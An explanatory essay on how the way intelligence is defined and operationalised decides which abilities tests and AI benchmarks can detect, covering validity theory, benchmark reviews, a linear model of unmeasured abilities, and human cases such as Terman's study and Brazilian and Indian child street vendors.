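# How the definition of intelligence decides which abilities researchers see

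## What does it mean to define and measure intelligence?

Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so psychologists infer it from how people perform on tests, and AI researchers infer it from their systems' scores on sets of tasks. Before either group can choose its tasks, someone has to define what counts as intelligent. That definition shapes the tasks and the scoring, so researchers may never see an ability that it leaves out.

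The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, illustrated the problem with a parable. The only flying animals known on a large Nordic island are seagulls. Two philosophers who live there try to define flying. They reject moving through the air, because a tossed pebble does that, and staying aloft, because clouds and children's balloons do that for a very long time. They also reject having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. They give up on a definition and rely on the one thing they are sure of, which is that seagulls fly. They set up two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other tracking an invention whose inventor says it can fly. If they can never tell which is which, the invention has passed the Seagull Test.

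They have a decent reason for choosing this test. They want certainty, and anything that no experiment can distinguish from a flying seagull surely flies. They also try to be fair by using a radar screen to hide beaks and feathers, which they regard as superficial. Bullets, soap bubbles and snowballs fail the test, as they should, but so would helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, beetles, hummingbirds and albatrosses. French suspects that only seagulls would pass, and maybe only seagulls from that island.

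The philosophers partly foresee this. They offer the test as a sufficient condition for flight, so a machine that fails it might still be able to fly. This position is careful but probably hard to maintain. If the island has only one test for flight and uses it to certify machines, people will end up with a list of flying things that leaves out the helicopter.

French criticized the Turing Test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine is intelligent if an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with it and with a person cannot tell them apart. French agreed that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but he objected that the test detects only humanlike intelligence. The test also doesn't measure degrees of intelligence, so a sparrow and a dog both fail, although most people would consider the dog more intelligent.

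### From a definition to a number

Unlike the islanders, most testers start from a definition of the property they want to measure, which psychologists call a construct. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) describe a psychological construct as a concept for some aspect of mind or behaviour that researchers cannot observe and have to infer from patterns in what people think, feel and do. Anxiety and self-esteem are examples. Operationalisation is the step from the definition to particular tasks and a scoring rule. AI researchers usually do this by building a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare systems. Psychologists more often use a test battery, a set of tests whose results they combine or read together.

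*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks GSM8K, a 2021 benchmark for language models, into a construct, tasks and a scoring rule. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The tasks are grade-school word problems with short answers. The scoring rule is exact match with a stored answer. In a problem of this kind, Maya might buy three boxes of twelve pencils and give nine away, and the model has to work out how many she has left. The stored answer is 27, so a model that answers 27 gets the point and a model that answers 26 gets nothing. The model's score on the whole benchmark is a single number, the share of problems it answers correctly, say 90%.

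Each step leaves something out. Word problems don't test proofs or the ability to find a question worth asking. Exact-match scoring checks only the final answer, so a sound method with one slip gets the same zero as nonsense, while a lucky guess gets full marks. The average then hides which problems went wrong, and two models at 90% may be weak in quite different areas. GSM8K could still be the right benchmark for somebody choosing a model to check arithmetic homework, but it is a mistake to read the 90% as an amount of mathematical reasoning. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men*, the American journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned of the same mistake with intelligence tests. He argued that because the results are numbers, people easily mistake the test for a measure like a foot rule or a pair of scales.

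Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a more careful version of the chain from political science. It has four levels. The top level is the background concept, the loose bundle of meanings that people attach to a word such as "reasoning". The second is an explicit definition that ties the word to things an observer could see. The third is the instruments, including the scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements. Separating the levels is useful because they give rise to different disputes. People can argue over whether a definition captures what they care about or whether the tasks fit the definition, and these arguments call for different expertise.

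In this account, AI researchers often go straight from a loose concept to an instrument for measuring it. For example, the benchmark MATH starts from the idea of problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath starts from what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Both yield a score for "mathematical reasoning", but a system could do well on MATH and have little to offer on FrontierMath. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured its construct.

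The range of abilities researchers see still narrows when they write a definition down. Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence in the abstract as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using perceptual and cognitive processes. To make that measurable, they replace the novel goal with a novel standardised task, scored against widely agreed criteria. This change is sensible because two examiners could otherwise give the same person different scores, but it also excludes every goal without an agreed right answer.

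### Boring's definition

One way to avoid asking whether the tests match the construct is to let the tests define it. The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring did this in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), a magazine article for the general public, with a sentence that psychology students still learn, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He was writing after the US Army had tested recruits on a large scale during the First World War. According to the teaching site History Matters, the Army's testing gave psychology new credibility and also set off a public quarrel over whether the tests were valid.

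The narrow definition turns claims about intelligence into claims about test scores, which anybody can check. Boring could report that adults' scores hardly change when they retake a test, and that children improve with age while keeping roughly the same rank in their group. The definition also helped him answer a public scare. Army psychologists had found that the average American adult had a "mental age" of about fourteen, and newspaper readers concluded that the average adult had the mind of a fourteen-year-old. Boring answered that the capacity the tests measure stops growing in adolescence, much as height stops at about twenty. Skill and knowledge presumably keep growing through adult life.

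Boring's definition excluded everything else that people mean by "intelligence". Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests. Boring accepted that they had the knowledge and skill the army needed, and supposed that they had acquired it relatively late. Similarly, he wrote that if people who work slowly and accurately do the job more smoothly than their quicker rivals, they have a special ability that is not intelligence as the tests test it. He wished psychologists had picked a more technical term, but he thought the ordinary one need do no harm as long as readers remembered its restricted meaning. That was optimistic, because in the same article he complains that psychologists themselves are apt to forget the special abilities.

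Boring's position also has a philosophical drawback. Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, calls it "proto-operationism" because it came four years before the physicist Percy Bridgman published the book that launched operationism. In its strict form, operationism holds that a concept means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that a measurement method that defines its own concept is automatically valid, by convention. Nobody could then object that an intelligence test had missed some part of intelligence, because whatever it missed would not be intelligence. Bridgman also held that two different sets of operations strictly give two concepts, so each different intelligence test would define a different intelligence.

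Boring's position was milder than the slogan "intelligence is what the tests test" suggests. He wrote that intelligence must be defined this way "at the start", and he expected later observation to extend the definition. He also looked for something the various tests had in common, though a strict operationist would have no grounds to assume that it existed.

The idea still has defenders. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously (2014)* argues that an intelligence score may be an index, like the Dow Jones average of share prices, and need not reflect any single thing inside the head. On this view, the choice of subtests determines what the index means, and people choose between indexes for practical reasons, such as how well each predicts success at school or work. Anyone who accepts this has a strong reason to ask who chose the subtests and for what purpose. If a society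 came to value a different skill and added it to the index, people with that skill would count as more intelligent even though their abilities had not changed.

### Validity and the two errors

Most specialists in testing instead kept the construct separate from the score, so a score can fail to measure the construct. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the way people interpret a score and act on it, which makes validity a property of the interpretation. The same 90% on GSM8K may therefore be a valid measure of skill at school word problems but not of intelligence.

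Messick named two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which a test leaves out part of what its makers claim to measure. Lippmann (1922), in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, imagined a committee of sporting experts told to measure the true athletic capacity of all men, using tests that take no more than an hour and suit large numbers of men at once. The time limit alone would exclude the ability to run a marathon, which takes longer than an hour.

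The second threat is construct-irrelevant variance, which means differences in score that come from something other than the property of interest. A history examination in difficult prose will give poor readers low marks even if they know the history, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores instead. A pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test will score too high, and so will a musician who has practised the sight-reading piece for years.

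A test can therefore lead people into two errors: missing an ability that is there, or crediting one that is not. Underrepresentation and irrelevant difficulty both lead to misses. Irrelevant easiness leads to false credit, and so can underrepresentation, when somebody does well on the narrow part that the test covers and the examiner assumes the rest. Guarding against one error often makes the other more likely. An examiner who accepts only complete written arguments will pass few guessers, but will also fail people who can solve the problem but cannot write. Multiple choice lets both groups pass. The Seagull Test is an extreme case, with almost no false credit and a great many misses. Neither error is possible under a strict reading of Boring's sentence.

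The definition determines which differences in score count as irrelevant. Messick's example is a pupil's skill in communicating mathematical ideas. An examiner testing mathematical knowledge might well treat that skill as contamination and try to remove its influence. But the American national council of mathematics teachers had adopted a broader construct, "mathematical power", which includes communication, so an examiner testing for that should measure the same skill. The same issue arises with one of French's Turing Test questions, which asks the candidate to rate "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear. French thought the answer would expose a machine that had not lived a human life. Whether that counts against the machine's intelligence depends on whether the definition includes human associations.

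### Competence and performance

Even a test with well-chosen tasks records only performance, which is what someone or something does on one occasion under particular conditions. Competence is the underlying ability, and it can differ greatly from performance. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence by a person's maximum capacity because people who score high on formal tests do not always use that capacity in daily life. Intelligence correlates at only about 0.45 with how much intellectual activity people typically engage in. Solving an unfamiliar problem is good evidence of the ability to solve it, once luck and prior exposure are ruled out. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, because it has many more possible explanations, including fatigue, unclear instructions and lack of interest.

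For an AI system, the test conditions include the harness, or scaffolding, which is the software around the model that sets its tools, memory and answer format. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI institutes, lists scaffolding design among the additional things evaluators have to consider when they test AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out long tasks. Answer format can also affect scores on simple question-and-answer benchmarks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 21.1% of benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for passing data between programs, which can be hard for a model to produce. A model that reasons correctly but misplaces a bracket might score zero for reasoning. The reviewers recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries, so that evaluators can distinguish formatting errors from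 reasoning errors.

These distinctions matter most for claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has several competing definitions, most of which refer to human-level ability across many tasks. Anyone who says that a system has or has not reached AGI is judging its competence over a range of tasks that nobody has fully listed, using its performance on the benchmarks that researchers have so far thought to build.

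## How can a definition make an ability invisible?

Researchers can miss an ability at any step between defining intelligence and scoring it. The ability can also fail to develop because nobody gains by working on it, which is a different problem and needs a different remedy.

### Five routes

The most direct way a definition can hide an ability is by excluding it, as when Boring placed the skill of slow, accurate workers outside intelligence. Testing more of these workers wouldn't have changed this, because he would have classified the results the same way.

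Sometimes the definition includes an ability but no task tests it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, imagine an engineer who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo, tunes it only on handball and badminton, and ends up with one that can't play polo. Real benchmarks have similar gaps. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, describe a human resources employee who has to work out staff service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the task is hard because the facts are spread across a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and some former employees, and these sources may conflict. The study used an automated procedure to code what the papers for 522 prominent AI benchmarks stated. About 60% of the papers mentioned some organisational condition, such as scattered information or divided authority.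 Only 23% claimed to build one into the tasks, and 16% measured its effect separately.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both consist of real professional work, but they claim no organisational condition. In each, the AI system works alone and has the relevant materials from the start. The coding could miss conditions that a benchmark's paper didn't describe, and two of the study's four authors work at Mercor, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Coverage is improving. Only one of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023 claimed an organisational condition, compared with 42 of the 129 from 2026.

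A benchmark can also fail to measure the property it claims to measure, if its tasks depend mostly on something else. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that models' rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

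A test can hide an ability that its tasks do sample by giving it little weight in the score. If a driving examiner gives 95 marks for steering and 5 for using the mirrors, and the pass mark is 90, a candidate who never uses the mirrors can pass. Hua (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, examined cases from three benchmarks, GDPval, OfficeQA Pro and APEX-SWE, and found that the scoring in all three covered less than the work the task required. In 13 tasks, the test code would pass work that had altered established content from the source data, even though an employer would presumably care a great deal about such a change.

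A test's format can also hide an ability. A chess master who must send her moves in a notation she never learned will lose to a beginner who knows it. A harness that withholds memory or tools can likewise hide an AI model's abilities, which is why the harness matters so much in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games.

Desai and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to find out what makes two benchmarks rank the models alike. Among the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a score format predicted agreement between rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a named concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a stored label, and free answers graded by another language model. Someone who picks a model from a "reasoning" ranking is therefore partly picking it for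 how it handles the answer format. This doesn't prove that any format hid an ability, since models may really differ in how well they write free answers.

The last way a definition can hide an ability is that people put money and effort into what is scored, so the ability never develops or nobody studies it. If a school's funding depends on its mathematics results and it drops music lessons, a musical pupil may never learn to play. Even a better test, given to that pupil at sixteen, would correctly show no musical skill. Because that result is accurate, the loss would be visible only in a comparison with a school that had kept music lessons.

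### A linear model of what scores leave out

A small piece of algebra shows how general the problem is. Suppose that a system has n abilities, written as a list of numbers a, and that a test battery produces k scores, written as a list s. The model is

s = Aa + e

Here A is a table with one row for each test and one column for each ability. Each entry is how many points a test score rises when one ability rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The term e is random error, which averages to zero.

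If k is less than n, some nonzero change in abilities, v, satisfies Av = 0. A system with abilities a + v then has expected scores A(a + v) = Aa + Av = Aa, the same as a system with abilities a.

In the simplest case, the abilities are algebra, writing and negotiation, but there are only two tests, one for algebra and one for writing. The column for negotiation contains only zeros, so no change in negotiation affects either score. A less obvious case is a single examination that gives equal weight to algebra and geometry. If a pupil's algebra improves by ten points and her geometry falls by ten, her expected mark stays the same, although the examination covers both subjects. Repeating the examination reduces the error e but does not reveal the change v.

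Psychologists use models of this form, called latent factor models, to infer abilities from scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes how researchers have applied them to AI. These models normally explain many scores with a smaller number of abilities. This makes it possible to estimate the abilities, but it also rules out by assumption that there are more abilities than tests.

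Adding tests helps only if they draw on different mixtures of abilities, because tests with identical rows in A repeat the same measurement. In Desai and colleagues' data, rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks agreed with rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks about as well as rankings within either group agreed with each other. The two kinds of test may have nearly the same rows, or they may differ but the models that know more also reason better. These explanations are hard to tell apart using scores from a single set of models, and Desai and colleagues note that they did not adjust for a general ability that might drive performance on many benchmarks at once.

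The model makes several strong assumptions. It takes the list of abilities as given, but somebody has to write that list, and any ability the definition excludes will be missing from a. It treats abilities as adding up, so that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That fails when a task can't be done without a particular ability. For example, a pupil who can't read the word problems will score nothing on them, however good her arithmetic is. The model also uses the same table A for everyone, although one system may solve a problem by reasoning and another by remembering the answer.

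Finally, the model assumes that one more unit of ability always adds the same number of points. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that there is no good reason to assume this of any measure of general AI capability. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but we wouldn't call them 50% better.

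The main result doesn't depend on the relationship being linear. Any continuous rule that turns n freely varying abilities into fewer than n scores must give the same scores to some systems with different abilities. The algebra doesn't show whether real systems ever differ in ways the scores miss. If negotiation ability always rose in step with writing ability, leaving out the negotiation test would lose no information.

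### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose that system P scores 90, 90 and 30 on three abilities, and system Q scores 60, 60 and 95. P leads by 90 to 60 on a test of the first two abilities, but Q leads by 71.7 to 70 on the average of all three. The ranking reverses only because the average includes the third ability.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Average of first two | Average of all three |
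|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 | 30 | 90 | 70 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 95 | 60 | 71.7 |

Whether including the third ability puts Q ahead depends on its weight. If it counts for 10% of the total and the other two share the rest equally, P wins by 84 to 63.5. Q takes the lead when the weight passes about 32%, so equal weighting, at about 33% each, only just favours Q. A developer who announces that a benchmark "covers" all three abilities therefore tells buyers very little about which system will win.

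The overall result also depends on the scale used for each test. If the examiners had marked the top of the third test a little more severely, giving Q 89 instead of 95 and leaving P at 30, P would have won by 70 to 69.7. Q would still have been far ahead on the third ability, but the overall result would have changed because averaging treats points on different tests as interchangeable.

A buyer can avoid the problem by looking at the three numbers separately and deciding which matter for the job. This works only for abilities that somebody has tested. The buyer has to guess at the rest from existing scores.

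### Predicting the ability that nobody tested

The accuracy of that guess depends on the correlation, r, between the tested and untested abilities. If a system scores 2 standard deviations above average on the tested ability, the best linear prediction is that it scores 2r standard deviations above average on the untested one. (A standard deviation measures how widely a group's scores spread around their average.) The spread that remains around this prediction is √(1 − r²) standard deviations.

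At a correlation of 0.7, this excellent scorer's predicted level on the untested ability is 1.4 standard deviations above average, with a remaining spread of 0.71. At a correlation of 0.2, the prediction is only 0.4, with a spread of 0.98. Without any test, the prediction would be 0 and the spread 1, so the weak correlation removes almost none of the uncertainty. If the abilities follow a bell curve, the chance that the scorer is below average on the untested ability is about 1 in 40 at a correlation of 0.7 and about 1 in 3 at 0.2.

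Benchmark scores can also be negatively correlated. Desai and colleagues found that models that did better on refusal benchmarks tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model is too cautious. A buyer who sees only a high refusal score should therefore expect the model to do worse on over-refusal.

A correlation between abilities depends on the group being measured, because it reflects whatever makes the members of that group differ. Among children aged four to twelve, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. Among adults, the correlation mostly disappears.

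Language models differ from one another for reasons that have no close human parallel. Kearns argues that model size, the number of adjustable values in the network, predicts performance so strongly that the "abilities" factor models extract from AI scores are often proxies for size. In a mixed group of small and large models, two abilities may correlate at 0.7 mainly because both improve with size. If a buyer is choosing among five models of about the same size, the correlation among those five could be much lower. Assuming that a correlation found in people also holds for machines is even riskier. A person who can multiply eight-digit numbers in her head can almost certainly read and explain a story, but a pocket calculator that does the same multiplication can't read at all.

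Whether a narrow battery is good enough therefore depends heavily on the measured correlations between tested and untested abilities, but these have to come from the kind of system the tester wants to judge. The correlations may also change if developers train for the tested ability and not the untested one.

### When research follows the score

In the linear model, a developer who works only to raise the scores gains nothing from a change v that affects none of them. Abilities that the scores don't measure therefore improve only as a side effect of other work. There is reasonably good evidence that AI researchers direct their effort this way, but weaker evidence about what the field has lost as a result.

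Benchmarks became central to AI partly because funders wanted them. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that, until the late 1980s, had competing theories of intelligence and no shared way to settle disputes among them. Major funders, above all the US defence research agency DARPA, then pushed researchers towards common tasks with shared data and automatic scoring. Researchers could now compare their systems even if they disagreed about what intelligence is. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) also credits benchmarks with leaving well-resourced institutions to pay for building the datasets and with showing researchers quickly whether a new method is better.

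Koch and colleagues also measured how concentrated research was on a few datasets in 133 areas of machine learning between 2015 and 2020. They used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when researchers use every dataset equally and 1 when they all use the same one. By 2020 the median area had a coefficient of 0.60. They estimated from a model that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 over the period, though the trend was weaker in language research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks, and only about 7.5% of papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose. Some concentration is healthy, because a comparison needs a shared test. The figures also predate the present generation of language models.

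In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks to the US government's catalogue of occupations. The tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. By their estimate, 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, yet management supplied only 1.4% of the examples and law 0.3%. They think this is mainly because researchers prefer tasks that are easy to state and check, which fits the pattern, though the counts alone can't establish it. With so few legal tasks, public benchmarks would provide little evidence of whether agents are good or bad at legal work, even though general training may have taught them a good deal of it.

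This pull would matter less if the benchmarks measured their constructs well, but the review by Bean and colleagues, which found so many contested definitions, gives further reasons to doubt that they do. Of the 445 benchmarks it covered, which appeared between 2018 and 2024, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. 12.3% took all their items from readily available data, and another 27.0% took some of their items from it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a benchmark of AIME questions would not reveal how badly a model handles large numbers.

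Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Without them, researchers can't tell whether a one-point lead is real, and they may spend months imitating a method that scored higher by chance. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

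It is harder to establish whether all this has made the field miss anything important. Lotfi and colleagues point to neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. Around 2000, a rival method called support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time, and most researchers moved to it. The LSTM, a neural network design from 1997, attracted little notice for about a decade before it came to power voice assistants. Similarly, neural approaches to translation existed by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014, when there was enough data and computing power for neural ones to compete.

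In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) think the same pressure now favours neural networks. If researchers can publish well only by setting a record, they argue, improving a proven method is the safest choice. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their case that existing benchmarks suit deep learning, because developers can reliably raise its scores by making models bigger, and that this partly explains why several rival approaches faded after about 2014. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that having many benchmarks doesn't fully solve the problem, since researchers can then report the ones on which their model does best.

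One good objection is that benchmark-driven research has been very successful. Lotfi and colleagues accept this but reply that benchmarks could only select from ideas that somebody was still working on, and that a few researchers kept working on neural networks while other methods scored better. The history also supports the objection, however, because a benchmark, the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition, brought most of the field back to neural networks.

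The other objection is that nobody can observe an invention that never happened, and that every example in the argument eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. The comparison is a fair argument for funding some work that no benchmark rewards, but it gives no estimate of how much has been lost. Industrial priorities and the cost of computing would also have narrowed research to some extent anyway.

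## What have intelligence tests missed in people and animals?

When a person or an animal fails a test, researchers can try a different one, as psychologists and biologists have done for more than a century. A few of their best-known cases are well supported, but others involved only a few subjects or show less than people usually claim.

### Terman's rejected laureates

In 1921 the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began to search California for children with very high IQs, whose careers he followed and encouraged. His team tested several thousand children and studied 1,528. Two of the boys who missed the cutoff later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, had an IQ of 129 on Terman's test, according to Nature (2016). Luis Alvarez, who won in 1968 for work with hydrogen bubble chambers, also scored too low. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than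 You Think* adds that none of the children Terman accepted won a Nobel Prize.

This is weaker evidence against the test than it sounds. Shockley's IQ of 129 put him in about the top 3% of children, but Terman's cutoff was higher. *Recognizing Spatial Intelligence* gives it as 135, and other accounts as 140. Luck also matters a good deal for children near the cutoff. If IQ has a standard deviation of 15 and two sittings of the test correlate at 0.9, a child's score will typically fall about 5 points from the child's long-run average. A child whose average is 135 would then reach 140 on only about one sitting in seven.

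The best reply to the story is in the title of a paper by Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*. A base rate is how common something is in a population, and Nobel Prizes are extremely rare. If one child in a million wins one, and the children Terman selected were a hundred times as likely to win as other children, the expected number of winners among the 1,528 he selected is 0.15. He should have expected to find none, even if the test worked well.

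Other people have blamed the content of the test. The psychologist Julian Stanley, who later founded a long-running study of mathematically gifted children, suspected that Terman would have caught both boys with a reliable test of quantitative reasoning. *Recognizing Spatial Intelligence* suggests instead that the test had too few items on spatial ability, the ability to picture shapes and turn, fold or combine them in the mind. Nobody can choose between these explanations without separate childhood scores for the two boys.

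### Spatial ability and the talent search

Large samples make a much stronger case for spatial ability. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2009), in *Spatial Ability for STEM Domains*, used data from Project Talent, which tested about 400,000 American high-school students in 1960 and followed them up 11 years after they left school. In one kind of spatial item, students saw a flat pattern and had to say which solid it would make when folded. Of the students who later earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 45% had been in the top 4% on spatial ability.

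American talent searches, which look for gifted children to place in advanced courses, have mostly selected on mathematical and verbal scores. Wai and colleagues calculated that selecting the top 1% in mathematics and the top 1% in verbal ability from the Project Talent students would miss 70% of the top 1% in spatial ability.

The 70% figure is partly a matter of arithmetic, because any two tests that correlate imperfectly will disagree a lot about who belongs in a very small top group. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.7, which is high, only a little over a quarter of the top 1% on one test will be in the top 1% on the other. So the 70% could arise even if spatial scores added little to what the searchers already knew. The important question is whether a spatial score improves predictions made from the other two scores.

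Researchers gave spatial tests to 13-year-olds who were already in a talent search, and decades later looked up their patents and publications. Vanderbilt University's *Early spatial reasoning predicts later creativity and innovation* (2013) reports that the spatial scores had predictive power beyond the mathematical and verbal ones. In the paper itself, by Kell, Lubinski and colleagues (2013), mathematical and verbal scores together accounted for 10.8% of the variation in these outcomes, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.6%. Most of the variation remained unexplained. Every child in the sample had also scored very well in mathematics or verbal reasoning, so the study excluded children gifted only in spatial thinking, whom the searches are most likely to miss.

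### Arithmetic at the market stall

The talent searches left out an ability, but a test can also miss an ability that it does cover. *Mathematics in the streets and in schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) compared how five children in Recife, Brazil, did arithmetic at work and on a test. The children, four boys and a girl aged 9 to 15, sold goods on the street or at markets. Interviewers approached them as customers and asked what various purchases would cost and how much change was due. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test based on those questions, with some word problems and some bare sums.

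At the stall, the children got 98.2% of 63 questions right. On the formal test of 99 questions, they got 73.7% of the word problems right but only 36.8% of the sums given without context.

Their methods explain much of the gap. One boy sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. To price ten, he started with 105 for three, doubled that to 210 for six, added another three to reach 315, and added one more to get 350. The method is slow, but he was counting coconuts at every step and could roughly keep track of his progress. In the formal test he had to multiply 35 by 4. He multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20 and carried the 2, but then added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying, and got 200. At the stall he had correctly charged 140 for four coconuts.

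The children always took the formal test second, so practice should, if anything, have helped them on it. But only five children took part, and a child who sells the same goods every day may know many of the prices by heart, get help from a parent, or try harder when money is involved.

In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested these objections on 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Undercover buyers asked for awkward amounts, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees, and paid with a 200-rupee note. Of 201 children in Kolkata, 95% to 98% got each transaction right by their second try, and most did the arithmetic in their heads. Only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard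 school test, although most had stayed at school long enough to learn how.

Help and calculators don't explain the result, since among 400 working children in Delhi, one used a calculator and 2% got help. Offering some of them money for correct answers made no detectable difference. Memory seems to have played a small part. When asked to price a hypothetical sale of their own goods, 96% of the children could do so at the usual price and 88% at a new price, while 61% could price a sale of two goods in unfamiliar units.

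Banerjee and colleagues also tested children from nearby schools who had no experience of selling. These schoolchildren did better on the school test, and 56% of those in Delhi could do the division, compared with 15% of the working children. But in a pretend market, only 51% to 69% of the schoolchildren got each transaction right, even with pen, paper and unlimited time. More than a third of the working children solved one applied problem that only 1% of the schoolchildren solved. The two groups differed in other ways, including about a year of schooling, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from working in a market.

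The Indian results are hard to reconcile with the common explanation of the Brazilian results, that the paper-and-pencil format hid what the children could do. When the interviewers in Kolkata read out the division problems, the children did even worse than on paper, and 3% got a new one right. The working children seem to have had a skill that depended on goods and prices, but to have lacked one that works on bare numbers. The school test measured the second skill accurately, but it would be a mistake to treat its result as a measure of arithmetic in general. A tester who judged the schoolchildren by the market test alone would make the same mistake.

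### Experts at the racetrack

The street vendors did well on something close to a school subject, but in 1986 Ceci and Liker's *A Day at the Races* looked at a skill that schools don't teach. Ceci and Liker asked 30 men who regularly went to the races to assess the horses in 10 real races and predict which horse the betting would make the favourite, rather than which would win. Fourteen of the men did this so well that Ceci and Liker classed them as experts.

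All 30 men then judged 50 invented races. The experts' choices fitted a complicated model in which the weight of one fact about a horse, such as its speed at the end of its last race, depended on several others. The experts had an average IQ of 100.8, and the other 16 men averaged 99.3. Ceci and Liker concluded that IQ had nothing to do with this expertise, and that a man with a low score could still reason in a very complex way.

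Detterman and Spry (1988) reanalyzed Ceci and Liker's data. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reports that their reanalysis found a correlation between IQ and success at picking the top horse of 0.35 among the experts and −0.25 among the others. The positive correlation among the experts suggests that IQ may matter to handicapping after all. But both groups were very small. With 14 people, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.74, so the data fit no relationship and a strong one about equally well. The same uncertainty undermines Ceci and Liker's original conclusion.

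The study still shows that people of average IQ can develop a complex skill. Hambrick and colleagues describe a similar finding in Baduk, the Korean name for the board game Go. In two brain-imaging studies, with 16 and 17 elite players, the players had an average IQ of about 93, some 8 points below the comparison groups, but also about a year less education. A larger study of 263 Go players found that reasoning test scores correlated with choosing good moves, at about 0.27, but not with rank. The reviewers consider the evidence on games inconclusive.

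Regular racegoers are also an unusual group to draw conclusions from. The University of Eastern Finland's *Men from Finland with higher IQ more likely to bet on horse racing* describes a study of more than 15,000 men that linked their military IQ tests to their online gambling. Men with higher IQs were more likely to bet on horses. This doesn't show who bets well, but it suggests that people choose this hobby partly for reasons related to IQ.

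In *A day at the stock market*, a follow-up to the racetrack study, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn found that the kind of knowledge the racetrack experts had did not carry over to an unfamiliar problem until somebody pointed out the similarities. Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence requires a novel goal, so it excludes years of practice at one familiar problem, and an IQ test that leaves out such practice has not missed any intelligence. A racehorse owner looking for advice should still care more about a handicapper's record than his IQ.

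### Practical intelligence

The psychologist Robert Sternberg has tried to include such skills in the definition of intelligence. He argues that conventional views of intelligence favour people with good memories and analytical skills, so testers may label people with other talents unintelligent. In the theory he sets out in *Successful intelligence* (2015), intelligence also includes creative skill in producing ideas and practical skill in using them.

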